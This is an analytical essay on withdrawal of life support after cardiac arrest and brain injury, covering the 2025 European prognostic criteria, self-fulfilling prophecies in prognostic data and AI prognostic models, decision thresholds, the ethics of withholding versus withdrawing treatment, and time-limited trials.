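The researchers recruited 38 international specialists, who met by video in groups of three or four and reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Each specialist then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The specialists spent 1,032 hours on this work and made 4,381 estimates, about three per patient.

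| Estimated chance of recovery | All experts put it lower | Experts disagreed | All experts put it at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more for 913 patients (63.8%), at 5% or more for 443 (31.0%), and at 10% or more for 203 (14.2%). The paper concludes that experts thought most of these patients had had some potential to recover. That is true only if one expert's estimate is enough to show potential, since the median estimate was below 1%. The result also depends on the size of the panel, because if six experts had reviewed each patient instead of three, at least one would have reached 1% more often.

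The study also doesn't show that 913 deaths were preventable. If 100 patients each had a 2% chance of recovery, about 98 would not have recovered even with full treatment. Some families would reasonably choose withdrawal at those odds, and Elmer and colleagues say their results don't show whether individual decisions were right. The study also counted patients as recovered if they were awake but dependent on others, a condition some people would not accept.

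The main limitation is that these are opinions about outcomes that nobody observed. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made death seem more inevitable than it was. They had also trained in hospitals that withdraw life support, so they had had little chance to find out when they had wrongly predicted death. The answer scale may have had the opposite effect, because five of its seven categories were above 1% and people tend to use the whole of a scale.

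The researchers had experts unknowingly review 34 cases a second time, at least a year later, and their answers usually matched. The experts also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, and the lowest estimated chance of recovery for any of them was in the 25–50% range. This shows that experts recognise patients who are likely to do well. Neither check tested whether two in 100 patients recover when an expert gives a 2% chance, which is the accuracy that matters for withdrawal.

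The timing of the decisions is also concerning. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons took place within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

### The 2025 European criteria

To prevent such early judgements, the current European guideline, *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025), advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heartbeat returns before they judge the brain's prognosis. They must first rule out other explanations for the coma, especially lingering sedation. Even short-acting propofol needs at least 24 hours to clear in most cases, and longer if the kidneys or liver are failing.

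If the patient still doesn't wake and obey commands, a poor outcome is likely when at least two of these six signs are present:

| Sign | Timing |
|---|---|
| The pupils don't react to light and the eyes don't blink when touched | 72 hours or later |
| Neither side of the brain's surface responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve at the wrist | 24 hours or later |
| The EEG is almost flat, or alternates between bursts and near-silence | After 24 hours |
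| Neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, is above 60 micrograms per litre of blood | 48 or 72 hours, or both |
| Continuous jerking of the whole body lasts at least 30 minutes | Within 72 hours |
| A CT or MRI scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen | CT early, then again at 72–96 hours if the first shows no damage; MRI on days 2–7 |

The guideline requires two signs because each can be wrong. In a large trial, when hospitals read their own patients' EEGs, the worst patterns had a specificity of 93%, so about seven in 100 patients who went on to do well had one of these patterns. If two signs each appeared in 5% of recovering patients, and their errors were unrelated, both would appear in only 0.25%. But the errors can be related. For example, lingering sedation can both weaken the blink reflex and suppress the EEG.

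Estimates for a single test also vary widely. Nolan and colleagues put the false positive rate of the wrist-nerve test at about 0.2% at 48–96 hours (a specificity of 99.8%), while Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.7%. A 2013 review found a risk of self-fulfilling prophecy in 64 of 73 studies of such tests, so most of them can't establish which estimate is right.

The evidence for the combined rule is better. Three studies with 1,791 patients tested the 2021 version, which used the same six signs, and found no false positives. One was in South Korea, where doctors withdrew support from only 0.9% of patients, so withdrawal could have hidden few errors.

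A strict rule leaves many patients without a clear answer. Under the 2021 version, almost half had an indeterminate prognosis, and 21% of those recovered. The 2025 version therefore adds signs of likely recovery for patients who have none of the six poor signs. The added signs are movement away from pain or towards its source, normal levels of neuron-specific enolase, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, and an MRI without the usual signs of damage from lack of oxygen. In one study, more than 80% of patients with two good signs and no poor ones recovered well.

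Good and poor signs sometimes appear together. In the same study, 104 patients had one poor sign and at least one good one, and 33 of them (32%) had a good outcome at six months. An AI advisor that counted only the poor signs would miss these patients' chance of a good outcome. For patients whose prognosis remains indeterminate, the guideline recommends continued observation and repeated tests.

### Patients in places that do not withdraw support

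*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find out what would have happened without withdrawal. It compared 497 patients from two international trials with patients in South Korean and Italian studies in which doctors rarely or never withdrew support. Doctors had withdrawn support from the 497 patients more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis.

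The researchers used facts such as age, the length of the arrest and the number of poor signs to estimate how likely doctors were to withdraw support from each patient. They then paired patients with similar probabilities and the same number of poor signs. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities after six months.

| | Patients whose support doctors withdrew | Matched Korean patients | Matched Italian patients |
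|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more poor signs: good outcome | None | 0 of 133 | 0 of 69 |
| Two or more poor signs: survived with severe disability | None | 20 of 133 (15%) | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| All matched patients: good outcome | At most 1 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |

None of the 202 matched controls in the first row recovered well, which is reassuring about the two-sign rule. The second row gives the researchers' estimate that, among patients with two or more poor signs whose life support was withdrawn, about 23% would have survived with a poor outcome if it had continued. Some people, but not all, would regard such survival as worse than death.

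According to the paper's summary, up to 18% of patients with an indeterminate prognosis might have had a good outcome if doctors had not withdrawn support. But that figure is 88 of 496, and the 496 include the patients with two or more poor signs. None of the controls with two or more poor signs recovered well, but among the rest, 55 of 148 matched Korean controls (37%) and 43 of 94 Italian ones (46%) did. If the matching is sound, the share of indeterminate patients who might have had a good outcome without withdrawal was at least twice the summary's figure.

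Those percentages may be too high. The researchers did not match patients on how long they had been unconscious, and half of the withdrawals took place more than 143 hours after the arrest. Some controls may already have been awake by then. Doctors may also have seen bad signs in the patients whose life support was withdrawn that the data don't include.

A broader comparison in the same paper is less alarming. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those whose life support was not withdrawn, about 31–32% had a good outcome in both kinds of place. Withdrawal could still have prevented some good recoveries. If it prevented 88 among the 2,768 eligible trial patients, the overall rate of good outcomes would fall by only about three percentage points, and slightly better care in the trials could offset that drop.

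### What zero good outcomes among 202 patients can rule out

Observing no recoveries doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If the true chance of a good outcome is *p*, the chance that none of 202 patients has one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 202 times. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^202 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/202) ≈ 0.0147

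The one-sided 95% upper bound on the recovery rate is therefore about 1.5%, or roughly three divided by the number of patients. At that rate, four or five of the 303 patients with two or more poor signs whose life support was withdrawn would have recovered had it continued. Including the unmatched controls with two or more poor signs gives zero recoveries among 413 patients and lowers the bound to about 0.7%, but those controls are less similar to the patients whose life support was withdrawn.

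The calculation accounts only for chance. It assumes that the controls represent the patients from whom doctors withdrew life support, and a larger sample would not correct a poor match between the two groups.

Many clinicians want a lower error rate than these data can establish. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers that Nolan and colleagues cite, 51% would accept a false positive rate of at most 0.1% for withdrawing support from someone who might otherwise recover. That rate is a share of the patients who recover, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.5% bound, which is a share of the patients with two or more poor signs. Showing that either rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients of the relevant kind without a single error. An advisor that reports "0% false positives" should also give the number of patients and the upper bound.

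### Traumatic brain injury

The evidence is weaker for traumatic brain injury, which is caused by a blow to the head. Researchers on TRACK-TBI, a study at US trauma centres, also compared patients whose doctors withdrew life support with similar patients whose treatment continued. A substantial minority of those whose treatment continued regained at least some independence within six months. However, both groups came from the same hospitals, so doctors may have continued treatment for reasons the data don't show.

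In *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury from trauma, stroke or lack of oxygen. Older patients were consistently more likely to have life support withdrawn, with the likelihood typically rising by 2–6% for each year of age. In one large study of traumatic brain injury, the odds of withdrawal for patients over 90 were more than twenty times those for 19-year-olds. Another study found that doctors withdrew support sooner from patients over 65 than from younger adults, although the younger group met more of the criteria for a poor prognosis.

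Race and insurance were also associated with withdrawal. Most of the studies that examined race found that doctors withdrew support more often from white patients. Among people with bleeding around the brain, the odds of withdrawal were 30% lower for Black patients and 60% lower for Hispanic patients. In a study of 37,931 patients, those with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, were 55% more likely than privately insured patients to have support withdrawn, and uninsured patients were 36% more likely. The review lists such associations without pooling them, and some probably reflect patients' or families' wishes.

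As with the dialysis scores, a model trained on such deaths partly predicts who will have support withdrawn. IMPACT and CRASH, two widely used calculators for traumatic brain injury, include age as an input and count a death after withdrawal like any other death. Older patients' brains recover less well on average, but the estimate for an 80-year-old also reflects doctors' readiness to withdraw support from older people, so using it to justify withdrawal would count the patient's age twice.

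### AI models for coma after cardiac arrest

Developers of EEG programs often try to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy by hiding the program's output from the treating doctors. Mertens and colleagues explain why this isn't enough. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a woman would recover with continued life support, but an older test wrongly indicates severe damage. Her doctors see only the older test and withdraw support. She dies, and the researchers count the program's correct prediction as an error. If they then adjust the program to fit the recorded outcomes, they make it more likely to repeat the older test's mistake.

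Hiding the EEG itself isn't acceptable either, because it can reveal seizures that need treatment. The paper recommends removing a patient from the study data if doctors use the experimental results in that patient's care.

The 2023 PhysioNet Challenge, an open competition, shows how little developers sometimes consider withdrawal. Teams wrote programs that used EEGs from about a thousand comatose patients at seven hospitals to predict recovery. The public data give each patient's final outcome but not whether doctors withdrew support, so teams couldn't separate deaths after withdrawal from other deaths. The organisers ranked programs by the share of poor outcomes each identified while wrongly predicting a poor outcome for no more than 5% of patients who did well. That 5% limit is fifty times the error rate that half of the surveyed clinicians would accept for withdrawal, though the ranking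 may be a sensible way to compare programs.

Other tools automate a single measurement and leave the prognosis to doctors. A pupillometer, for example, shines a standard light and scores the pupil's reaction, which can reveal a response too small to see by eye. Nolan and colleagues recommend using one where available. Software can make the measurement more consistent, but the cutoff used to interpret it still comes from studies of recorded outcomes, which software can't correct. In three studies, the score below which no patient did well varied from under 2.0 to 3.14, although scores of 3 or more count as normal.

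### How well the proposed remedies work

The strongest remedy is to use data from places where life support is not withdrawn, because researchers can observe what happens to the patients. But continuing treatment can leave more survivors in a vegetative state. Nolan and colleagues compare a northern European study, in which one of 243 survivors was in a vegetative state after six months, with an Italian study in which 61 of 195 were. Researchers can learn from places where treatment already continues for cultural, legal or religious reasons, but they could hardly ask other hospitals to do the same just to get better data.

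The data may also generalize poorly. In Lagebrant and colleagues' study, the heart was the presumed cause of 91% of arrests in the trials that allowed withdrawal and 65% in the comparison studies. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who never formally withdraw support may still treat patients less intensively when they expect them to die. Some self-fulfilling prophecies therefore probably remain.

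Expert adjudication, in which specialists estimate the missing outcome, can cover patients who have no comparable treated patient. It is slow, and it may pass on the experts' shared pessimism. Elmer and colleagues also warn against averaging estimates that rest on fundamentally different views of a patient. If one expert gives 0% and another 20%, a program trained on the average would report 10%, which neither expert believes. Keeping the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates as a range would show the doctor the disagreement.

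A third remedy is to delay the decision. Some patients will wake up in the meantime, so doctors no longer have to predict whether they will. In three studies that the guideline cites, between 22% and 34% of the patients who woke did so more than 48 hours after sedation stopped. The last patient to wake did so on day 11, 12 or 23, depending on the study, and most of those who woke late had a good outcome. Some of them probably woke late because their bodies cleared the sedatives slowly.

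But a late decision can still rest on weak evidence. Among Lagebrant and colleagues' patients, 71% of those whose support ended before the median time of 143 hours had two or more poor signs, against 54% of those whose support ended later. The matched controls for the later group also did better, with good outcomes in 23–30%, compared with 10–15% of the earlier group's controls. Doctors had apparently decided sooner in the clearer cases, then withdrawn support from many of the others without reaching a clear prognosis. Waiting gives patients time to wake and doctors time to repeat tests, but it doesn't by itself strengthen a prognosis based on one poor sign. Its value also depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

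The last remedy is to give less weight to outcomes that withdrawal affected. The simplest version leaves those patients out. In the invented hospital above, that would remove all 65 patients with a poor prediction, leaving no data on whether such predictions are right. The opposite extreme is to assume that everyone whose outcome is uncertain might have recovered. In the Pittsburgh study, this would raise the rate of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to guide anyone.

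Weighting works better when doctors treated similar patients differently. Suppose 20 patients have the same test results. Doctors withdraw support from 16, who die, and continue treating four, one of whom recovers. The raw records give a recovery rate of 5%. If each treated patient stands in for five, the estimate rises to 25%. This estimate is correct only if the four were typical of the 20. If doctors continued treatment because those four looked stronger, the true rate is probably lower, and the records can't show by how much.

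The method's estimates also become unstable where nearly everyone has support withdrawn. In the highest-risk tenth of Lagebrant and colleagues' scale, there were no matched Korean controls and only nine Italian ones, one of whom had a good outcome. That one patient raised the estimated recovery rate from 0% to 11%.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a related approach called prediction under intervention, in which the program estimates what would happen under a stated treatment. For withdrawal, it might estimate the chance of recovery if support continued for another two weeks, instead of the chance that the patient will die in hospital. This is the right thing to estimate, but doing so from old records requires the same assumption, that the data include everything that influenced the doctors.

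As with extubation tools, a randomised trial would avoid that assumption, but we wouldn't know which of the patients who died after withdrawal could have recovered. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials are expensive and take years, during which the program may become outdated.

They also discuss regular retraining, which many developers favour as a way to keep programs current. For a withdrawal advisor, retraining on every new death would speed up the feedback loop. At a minimum, developers would have to stop counting deaths after withdrawal as confirmed poor outcomes, and hospitals would have to record whether each death followed withdrawal, when the decision was made and whether a prediction influenced it. Where no comparable patient has continued treatment, the program has no sound basis for a percentage and should not give one.

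## Is a wrong recommendation to remove support worse than a wrong one to continue or add it?

Deciding whether to remove life support takes more than a reliable probability. If a patient has a 90% chance of breathing without the ventilator, whether to take the tube out today also depends on how bad a failed removal would be compared with more time on the machine. Any advisor that turns a probability into a recommendation makes this comparison, even if its designers never wrote one down. Whether wrongly removing support is the worse mistake depends on the treatment and the reason for stopping it, though many people assume it always is.

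### A threshold for liberation

Let *p* be the chance that the patient will manage without support. Let C be the cost of premature removal and D the cost of needless continuation, both in the same unit, such as days in intensive care. Removal goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C. Continuing is a mistake only if the patient would have managed, so its expected cost is *p* × D. Removal has the lower expected cost when

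(1 − *p*) × C < *p* × D, or *p* > C ÷ (C + D)

If premature removal is nine times as bad as needless continuation, the AI should recommend removal only when the probability that removal is right exceeds 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The formula can also be used to calculate the weights that a program's cutoff implies. If the extubation model's probabilities are accurate, its cutoff of 0.85 implies that premature removal is 5.7 times as bad as needless continuation. Lowering the cutoff to 0.65 reduces the ratio to 1.9, and the 50% cutoff on the prototype's screen implies that the errors are equally bad. The Shanghai dialysis model's cutoff of 52.9% implies a ratio of 1.1. A hospital that considers premature removal nine times as bad as needless continuation should use none of these cutoffs.

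In *Data Science for Extubation Prediction and Value of Information*, Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2019) measured the consequences of each decision in days of intensive care at a surgical unit in Taiwan. Their averages imply that a patient stays another 4.5 days after a successful extubation, 5.5 days if staff wait a day first, and about 21 days if extubation fails. Needless continuation therefore adds one day and premature removal adds 15.7, so extubating now shortens the expected stay only if the chance of success is above 94%. Since 93% of extubations at the hospital succeeded, the policy with the shortest expected stay, without further information, was to leave every patient's tube in for another day.

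Always waiting another day can't be right as a policy. If nothing changed overnight, the same calculation would favor waiting again the next morning, and no tube would ever come out. The figures assume that waiting a day prevents every failure, but a patient whose chances don't improve faces the same risk a day later. A failure adds 16.7 days compared with a success, so waiting makes up for the extra day only if it raises the chance of success by about six percentage points, here from 93% to 99%.

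An advisor that recalculates every hour could make this mistake much worse. One hour on the ventilator does so little harm compared with a failed extubation that the threshold would rise above 99%, and the program would recommend waiting hour after hour. D therefore has to cover the whole delay that the advice is likely to cause, not only the time until the next reading.

Tsai and colleagues also calculated how much time a prediction would save. A perfect one would save 0.93 days per patient. Their neural network, which predicted success for 11% of the extubations that failed and failure for 17% of those that succeeded, would save 0.65. The comparison is with leaving every tube in for another day, which isn't what the doctors did, although Tsai and colleagues describe the result as a saving over current clinical experience. The network had no estimated benefit when fewer than about 1% or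 more than about 33% of extubations failed, because its predictions were then not accurate enough to improve on treating every patient the same way.

### The same costs give the same threshold for starting

The threshold is the same for a patient who is not yet on a ventilator. Not starting ventilation does harm C if the patient needs it, which has probability 1 − *p*. Starting it does harm D if the patient doesn't need it, which has probability *p*. Doctors should therefore leave the patient off the ventilator when *p* > C ÷ (C + D). If C is nine times D, they would start ventilation when the chance of needing it exceeded 10%, and remove it when that chance fell below 10%.

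This is a standard result in medical decision theory. Pauker and Kassirer set out the approach in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treating a possible disease as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For life support, B corresponds to C and H to D.

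Death is as final for a patient who never received a ventilator as for one who was taken off it too soon, so the size of the harm can't by itself justify a stricter rule for stopping life support than for not starting it.

But the threshold can reasonably differ between patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a person minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. A patient who finds the ventilator terrifying might consider needless time on it twice as bad as other people do. The ratio then becomes nine to two, and the removal threshold drops from 90% to 82%. They also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the value. An advisor would do this if it counted survival with severe disability as "no recovery" and then also lowered the value of recovery because some survivors are disabled.

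### The cost of switching

Changing a treatment is itself a burden. Inserting a breathing tube requires sedation and carries risks even when the patient needs it, and a patient who has just come off the ventilator needs closer watching. On the scale where C is 9 and D is 1, suppose that starting support adds a burden of 0.5 and removing it adds 0.3, whatever happens afterwards.

- Remove support if (1 − *p*) × 9 + 0.3 < *p*, which means *p* above 93%.
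- Leave support off if (1 − *p*) × 9 < *p* + 0.5, which means *p* above 85%.

A patient with an 89% chance of managing without a ventilator should stay on one if already using it, and stay off if not. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for removing and adding support. Separate thresholds would also stop an advisor from changing its recommendation whenever the estimate moved by a point. But this reasoning favours whatever is happening now, so it counts against adding support as much as against removing it.

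The difference between the two errors depends on the treatment. It is close to zero for a small change in norepinephrine, because a nurse can adjust the pump in seconds, and large for ECMO, where both starting and stopping involve large blood vessels. It can also depend on consent. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* (Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to keep a pacemaker. Doctors would have to restrain or anaesthetise the patient to remove it, which is much more serious than declining to implant it.

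### Is stopping morally different from not starting?

Psychologists would attribute at least part of clinicians' reluctance to withdraw treatment to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Wilkinson and colleagues, who defend the equivalence view, call a non-rational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it "withdrawal aversion."

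They describe an invented baby, Paula, born at 23 weeks of pregnancy. She has a 40% chance of survival and, if she survives, a 15–20% chance of severe neurological impairment. Her doctors would have agreed not to resuscitate her, but the birth happened too quickly for her parents to think it over, and they asked the doctors to do everything possible. A week later, after talking to their family, the parents ask to stop treatment. The doctors refuse, even though Paula's odds haven't changed.

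Wilkinson and colleagues argue that nothing relevant to Paula's interests has changed either. If she dies, her prematurity is still the cause, and the doctors are just as responsible for choosing well. Treating the cases differently also leads to odd results. If Paula's ventilator came loose by accident, the doctors might feel free not to reconnect it, although they would have refused to disconnect it. If her parents had changed their minds just before the breathing tube went in, the doctors would have agreed not to insert it, but two minutes later they would have refused to remove it.

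Ursin (2019), in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, disagrees, and thinks medical guidelines should stop presenting withholding and withdrawing treatment as equivalent. Wilkinson and colleagues answer three of the arguments. To the first, that actively causing death differs morally from letting it happen, they reply that many ethicists and most legal systems class both as omissions, which is why many places allow doctors to turn off a ventilator but not to give a lethal injection. A legal label doesn't prove much about ethics, and their other reply is better, though it concerns treatment that doctors stop because resources are scarce. They argue that even if stopping treatment causes death more directly, we still need a reason to think this matters, because whether a patient should get a share of the scarce treatment doesn't depend on whether it has begun.

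Ursin's second argument is that taking a treatment away restricts people's autonomy more than withholding it, because they build plans around a treatment they already have. This applies to someone who has arranged ten years of work and family life around dialysis, but hardly to an unconscious patient who has been on a ventilator for three days. Wilkinson and colleagues would say that other things are not equal in the dialysis case, so it doesn't refute the equivalence view. That is correct, but it also means the view settles fewer real cases than it might seem to.

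The third argument is that doctors take on responsibility for a patient when they start treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that doctors usually had that responsibility before starting treatment, and would keep it after the treatment stopped.

Other critics point out that a real decision to stop support is never identical to a decision not to start it, because by the time doctors consider stopping, they have watched the patient for days and talked to the family. This extra knowledge often makes stopping easier to justify. A doctor deciding in an emergency department whether to start ventilation may know only the patient's age and a few test results, while one deciding on day six whether to stop it knows how the patient responded. Wilkinson and colleagues include better prognostic information among the conditions that can make the two decisions differ, and note that it would often favour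 withdrawing over withholding.

They accept three other such conditions. A family may be willing not to start a treatment but unwilling to stop it. A patient may have a claim to keep something made for them, such as an artificial leg. And removal may involve an invasive procedure, as with the pacemaker. An advisor could weigh each of these as a stated drawback or preference, without applying a general penalty to stopping.

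The doctor's intention doesn't separate withholding life support from withdrawing it either. Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with a bad side effect can be acceptable if the person doesn't intend the bad effect and the good effect is large enough. *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only* (Arima, 2025) defends using this doctrine to justify forgoing life support, against critics who say most people who forgo it intend the patient's death. Whichever side is right, the argument applies to both withholding and withdrawing.

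Doctors are divided, and their answers may depend on the question they are asked. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, a survey about critically ill children, 89% agreed that there was no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. Yet in *Withdrawing or withholding treatments in health care rationing*, an interview study also from Sweden, Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2022) point out that rationing rules often contain a "grandfather clause", which lets existing patients keep a drug that the health system refuses to new ones.

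The distinction between acting and not acting is even harder to apply to an AI advisor, because "stop" and "continue" are both recommendations and the program does the same thing to produce either. Staff also have to act to continue life support, since doctors must keep renewing the orders, as the *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* notes.

The equivalence view also gives designers a practical check. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that a doctor who is unwilling to stop a treatment should imagine an identical patient arriving tomorrow who isn't yet receiving it. If the doctor would be willing not to start the treatment, then to be consistent they should also be willing to stop it. Testers could do the same with software by entering one patient's details twice, changing only whether the treatment has begun. If the recommendation changed, the designers would have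 to give a reason, such as the burden of switching. The prognosis must be the same in both entries, because needing a ventilator is evidence of how ill someone is.

A related check applies when a doctor won't add support, such as increasing a patient's treatment from one vasopressor to two. The doctor can ask whether they would reduce the treatment to one if the patient were already on two. Wilkinson and colleagues say that answering no may indicate a bias towards the status quo.

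### What waiting can be worth

Irreversibility matters for the timing of a decision. Doctors who continue treatment today can still withdraw it tomorrow, but they usually can't reverse a withdrawal. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

In this invented example, a comatose patient has a 4% chance of recovery. Recovery scores 100, continuing life support to the end without recovery scores −6, and withdrawing it now scores 0. The team could also wait a few days, which subtracts 0.5 from the final score. Tests would then show whether the patient is among the one fifth of such patients who have a 20% chance of recovery or the four fifths who have none.

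| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw now | | 0 |
| Commit now to continuing | 0.04 × 100 − 0.96 × 6 | −1.76 |
| Wait, then continue only if the chance is 20% | 0.2 × (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 6) − 0.5 | 2.54 |

If the team had to commit today, it should withdraw support, because this patient's chance of recovery is below the break-even point of 6 ÷ 106, or 5.7%. But waiting is better than committing either way, because the team accepts a small harm now and the large one only for patients with a real chance. An advisor that can display only "remove" or "continue" can't recommend the best choice here, which is to continue until a named day and then decide again.

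Waiting has no such value if it can't change the decision. If the patient's chance were still 4% after the wait, the team would withdraw anyway, having lost 0.5. Even information that could change the decision may not justify the wait. If the tests split patients into halves with chances of 6% and 2%, waiting would be worth −0.32, because even the better half would be barely above the break-even point. The general rule in Pauker and Kassirer's paper uses two thresholds. Between them, the best choice is to get more information first, while outside them the answer is clear enough to act on.

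After a brain injury, much of the information about a patient's chances of recovery comes late. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on a study of US trauma records in which doctors withdrew support from 32,385 patients with severe traumatic brain injury, half of them within 46.4 hours. Ayham Alkhachroum, one of the researchers, says such patients may keep recovering for months or years. Some of the early withdrawals probably involved injuries that no one could survive, or patients who had refused such treatment in advance. In the other cases, doctors might have learned much more about the patient's chances by waiting a few more days.

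Death also hides mistaken withdrawals, which makes the estimated chance of recovery too low. This is a different reason for caution, because it doesn't make a mistaken withdrawal any worse. In the invented hospital of the previous section, 5 of the 65 patients with a poor prediction (7.7%) would have recovered with treatment, but doctors withdrew support from all 65, so the records showed 0%. With a break-even point of 5.7%, an advisor relying on those records would recommend withdrawal when it should recommend continuing. The remedy is to correct the estimate, or to use a range that includes the higher figure. Adding an arbitrary penalty for withdrawal would hide the problem and might be far too large or too small. Not starting a ventilator hides errors in the same way, so this reason for caution applies to any decision that leads to death, whether support is stopped or never started.

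Rules about futile treatment imply much heavier weights than the example. *Medical futility and its challenges* (Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri, 2016) describes the most cited definition, under which doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it was useless in the last 100 cases. People usually read this as a chance of success below 1%. Like the 1% threshold in the Pittsburgh study of cardiac arrest, this cutoff implies that a lost recovery is 99 times as bad as futile continuation. But 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and a 3% cutoff implies a ratio of only about 33 to one. Prince and colleagues call such cutoffs arbitrary, and note that people may reasonably want a very small chance when the alternative is certain death.

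### Time-limited trials

A time-limited trial puts the third row of the table into practice. The team and the patient or family agree to continue life support until a set date, when they will decide again, and they name the signs that would show it is working. Wilkinson and colleagues describe two versions. In one, treatment stops if the patient hasn't made measurable progress by that date. In the other, treatment stops on that date unless someone decides to renew it, which reverses the usual default in intensive care.

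The right length for a trial of treatment depends on when useful information will arrive. *When and for Whom Does Intensive Care Unit Admission Change the Prognosis*, a review of cancer patients, suggests one to four days for solid tumours with a poor outlook, and up to 8–12 days for blood cancers or less severe acute illness. An extension needs the same justification as the original trial. In the invented example, four fifths of patients have no chance left after the first wait, so a second would add another 0.5 of harm without helping them.

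Such trials also depend on doctors being willing to stop. *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care* explains that the law in most Australian jurisdictions treats stopping a non-beneficial therapy like never starting it, so clinicians can try a treatment without fearing that they won't be able to end it. If an advisor required much stronger grounds to recommend withdrawing treatment than withholding it, doctors might offer fewer trials to patients with doubtful prospects.

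The main evidence comes from *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Neville and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained doctors at three public hospitals in Los Angeles to use time-limited trials as the default plan for patients who seemed unlikely to benefit from intensive care but whose families wanted it. The training included practice meetings with actors playing relatives. They compared 113 patients treated before the training with 96 treated afterwards.

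| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had a formal family meeting | 60.2% | 95.8% |
| Day of first meeting (median) | 5.5 | 1 |
| Meetings that named signs of improvement to look for | 9 of 43 | 52 of 59 |
| Received mechanical ventilation | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| Days in intensive care (median) | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Days in intensive care, patients who died (median) | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| Days in intensive care, survivors (median) | 7.8 | 7.3 |
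| Died in hospital | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Intensive care stays became shorter, mainly among patients who died, while the death rate stayed the same. This pattern would fit with the trials ending treatment that wasn't working. However, the study had only 209 patients, so its results are compatible with a death rate about 13 percentage points higher or lower after the training. It also wasn't randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed, although stays were still about 25% shorter after adjusting for age, illness and hospital.

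Chang and colleagues also say that they can't tell which part of the programme worked. The fall in ventilation suggests that the early conversations mattered at least as much as the time limits, because a time-limited trial of ventilation still requires starting it. Some patients or families probably declined the ventilator after hearing the risks.

More importantly, the study doesn't test the benefit in the invented example, where waiting replaces immediate withdrawal and saves some people who would have died. The Los Angeles trials mostly replaced treatment with no agreed end, so their main effect was to shorten treatment. The same policy might lead to longer stays and more survivors at a hospital that withdraws support early, but this study can't show whether it would.

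*Time-limited trials for patients with critical illness* (2023) found 18 empirical studies and reports that the use of these trials in US intensive care units depends partly on the unit and the physician. *Characterizing the Use of Time-Limited Trials in Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure* (Moy, Law and colleagues, 2024) identified a trial for 36 of 176 patients at one academic hospital who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. The PAIR Center at the University of Pennsylvania is studying whether well-run time-limited trials shorten intensive care and improve families' experience. According to Tundra Space's *Optimizing Time-Limited Trials of Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Respiratory Failure*, the study will include 7,818 patients and finish in March 2028. It is observational, so it may still leave doubt about cause and effect.

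### The case against a standing preference for continuing

The points so far could suggest a rule that an advisor should recommend continuing life support when in doubt. Prince and colleagues describe an argument for a similar rule, that doctors should presume treatment is in the patient's interest because no one can guarantee it will fail, whereas withdrawal guarantees a worse outcome. This argument works only if death is worse than everything treatment might lead to.

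Welie and ten Have (2014) argue the opposite in *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment*. They consider forgoing life support usually the "morally safer route" once real benefit has become unlikely compared with the chance of harm. Patients on ventilators may be in pain, thirsty, frightened or delirious, and many can't tell anyone. Staff put tubes into their windpipes and blood vessels and suction their airways several times a day. A patient who will recover may think this well worth it, but a patient who will die anyway spends their last days this way.

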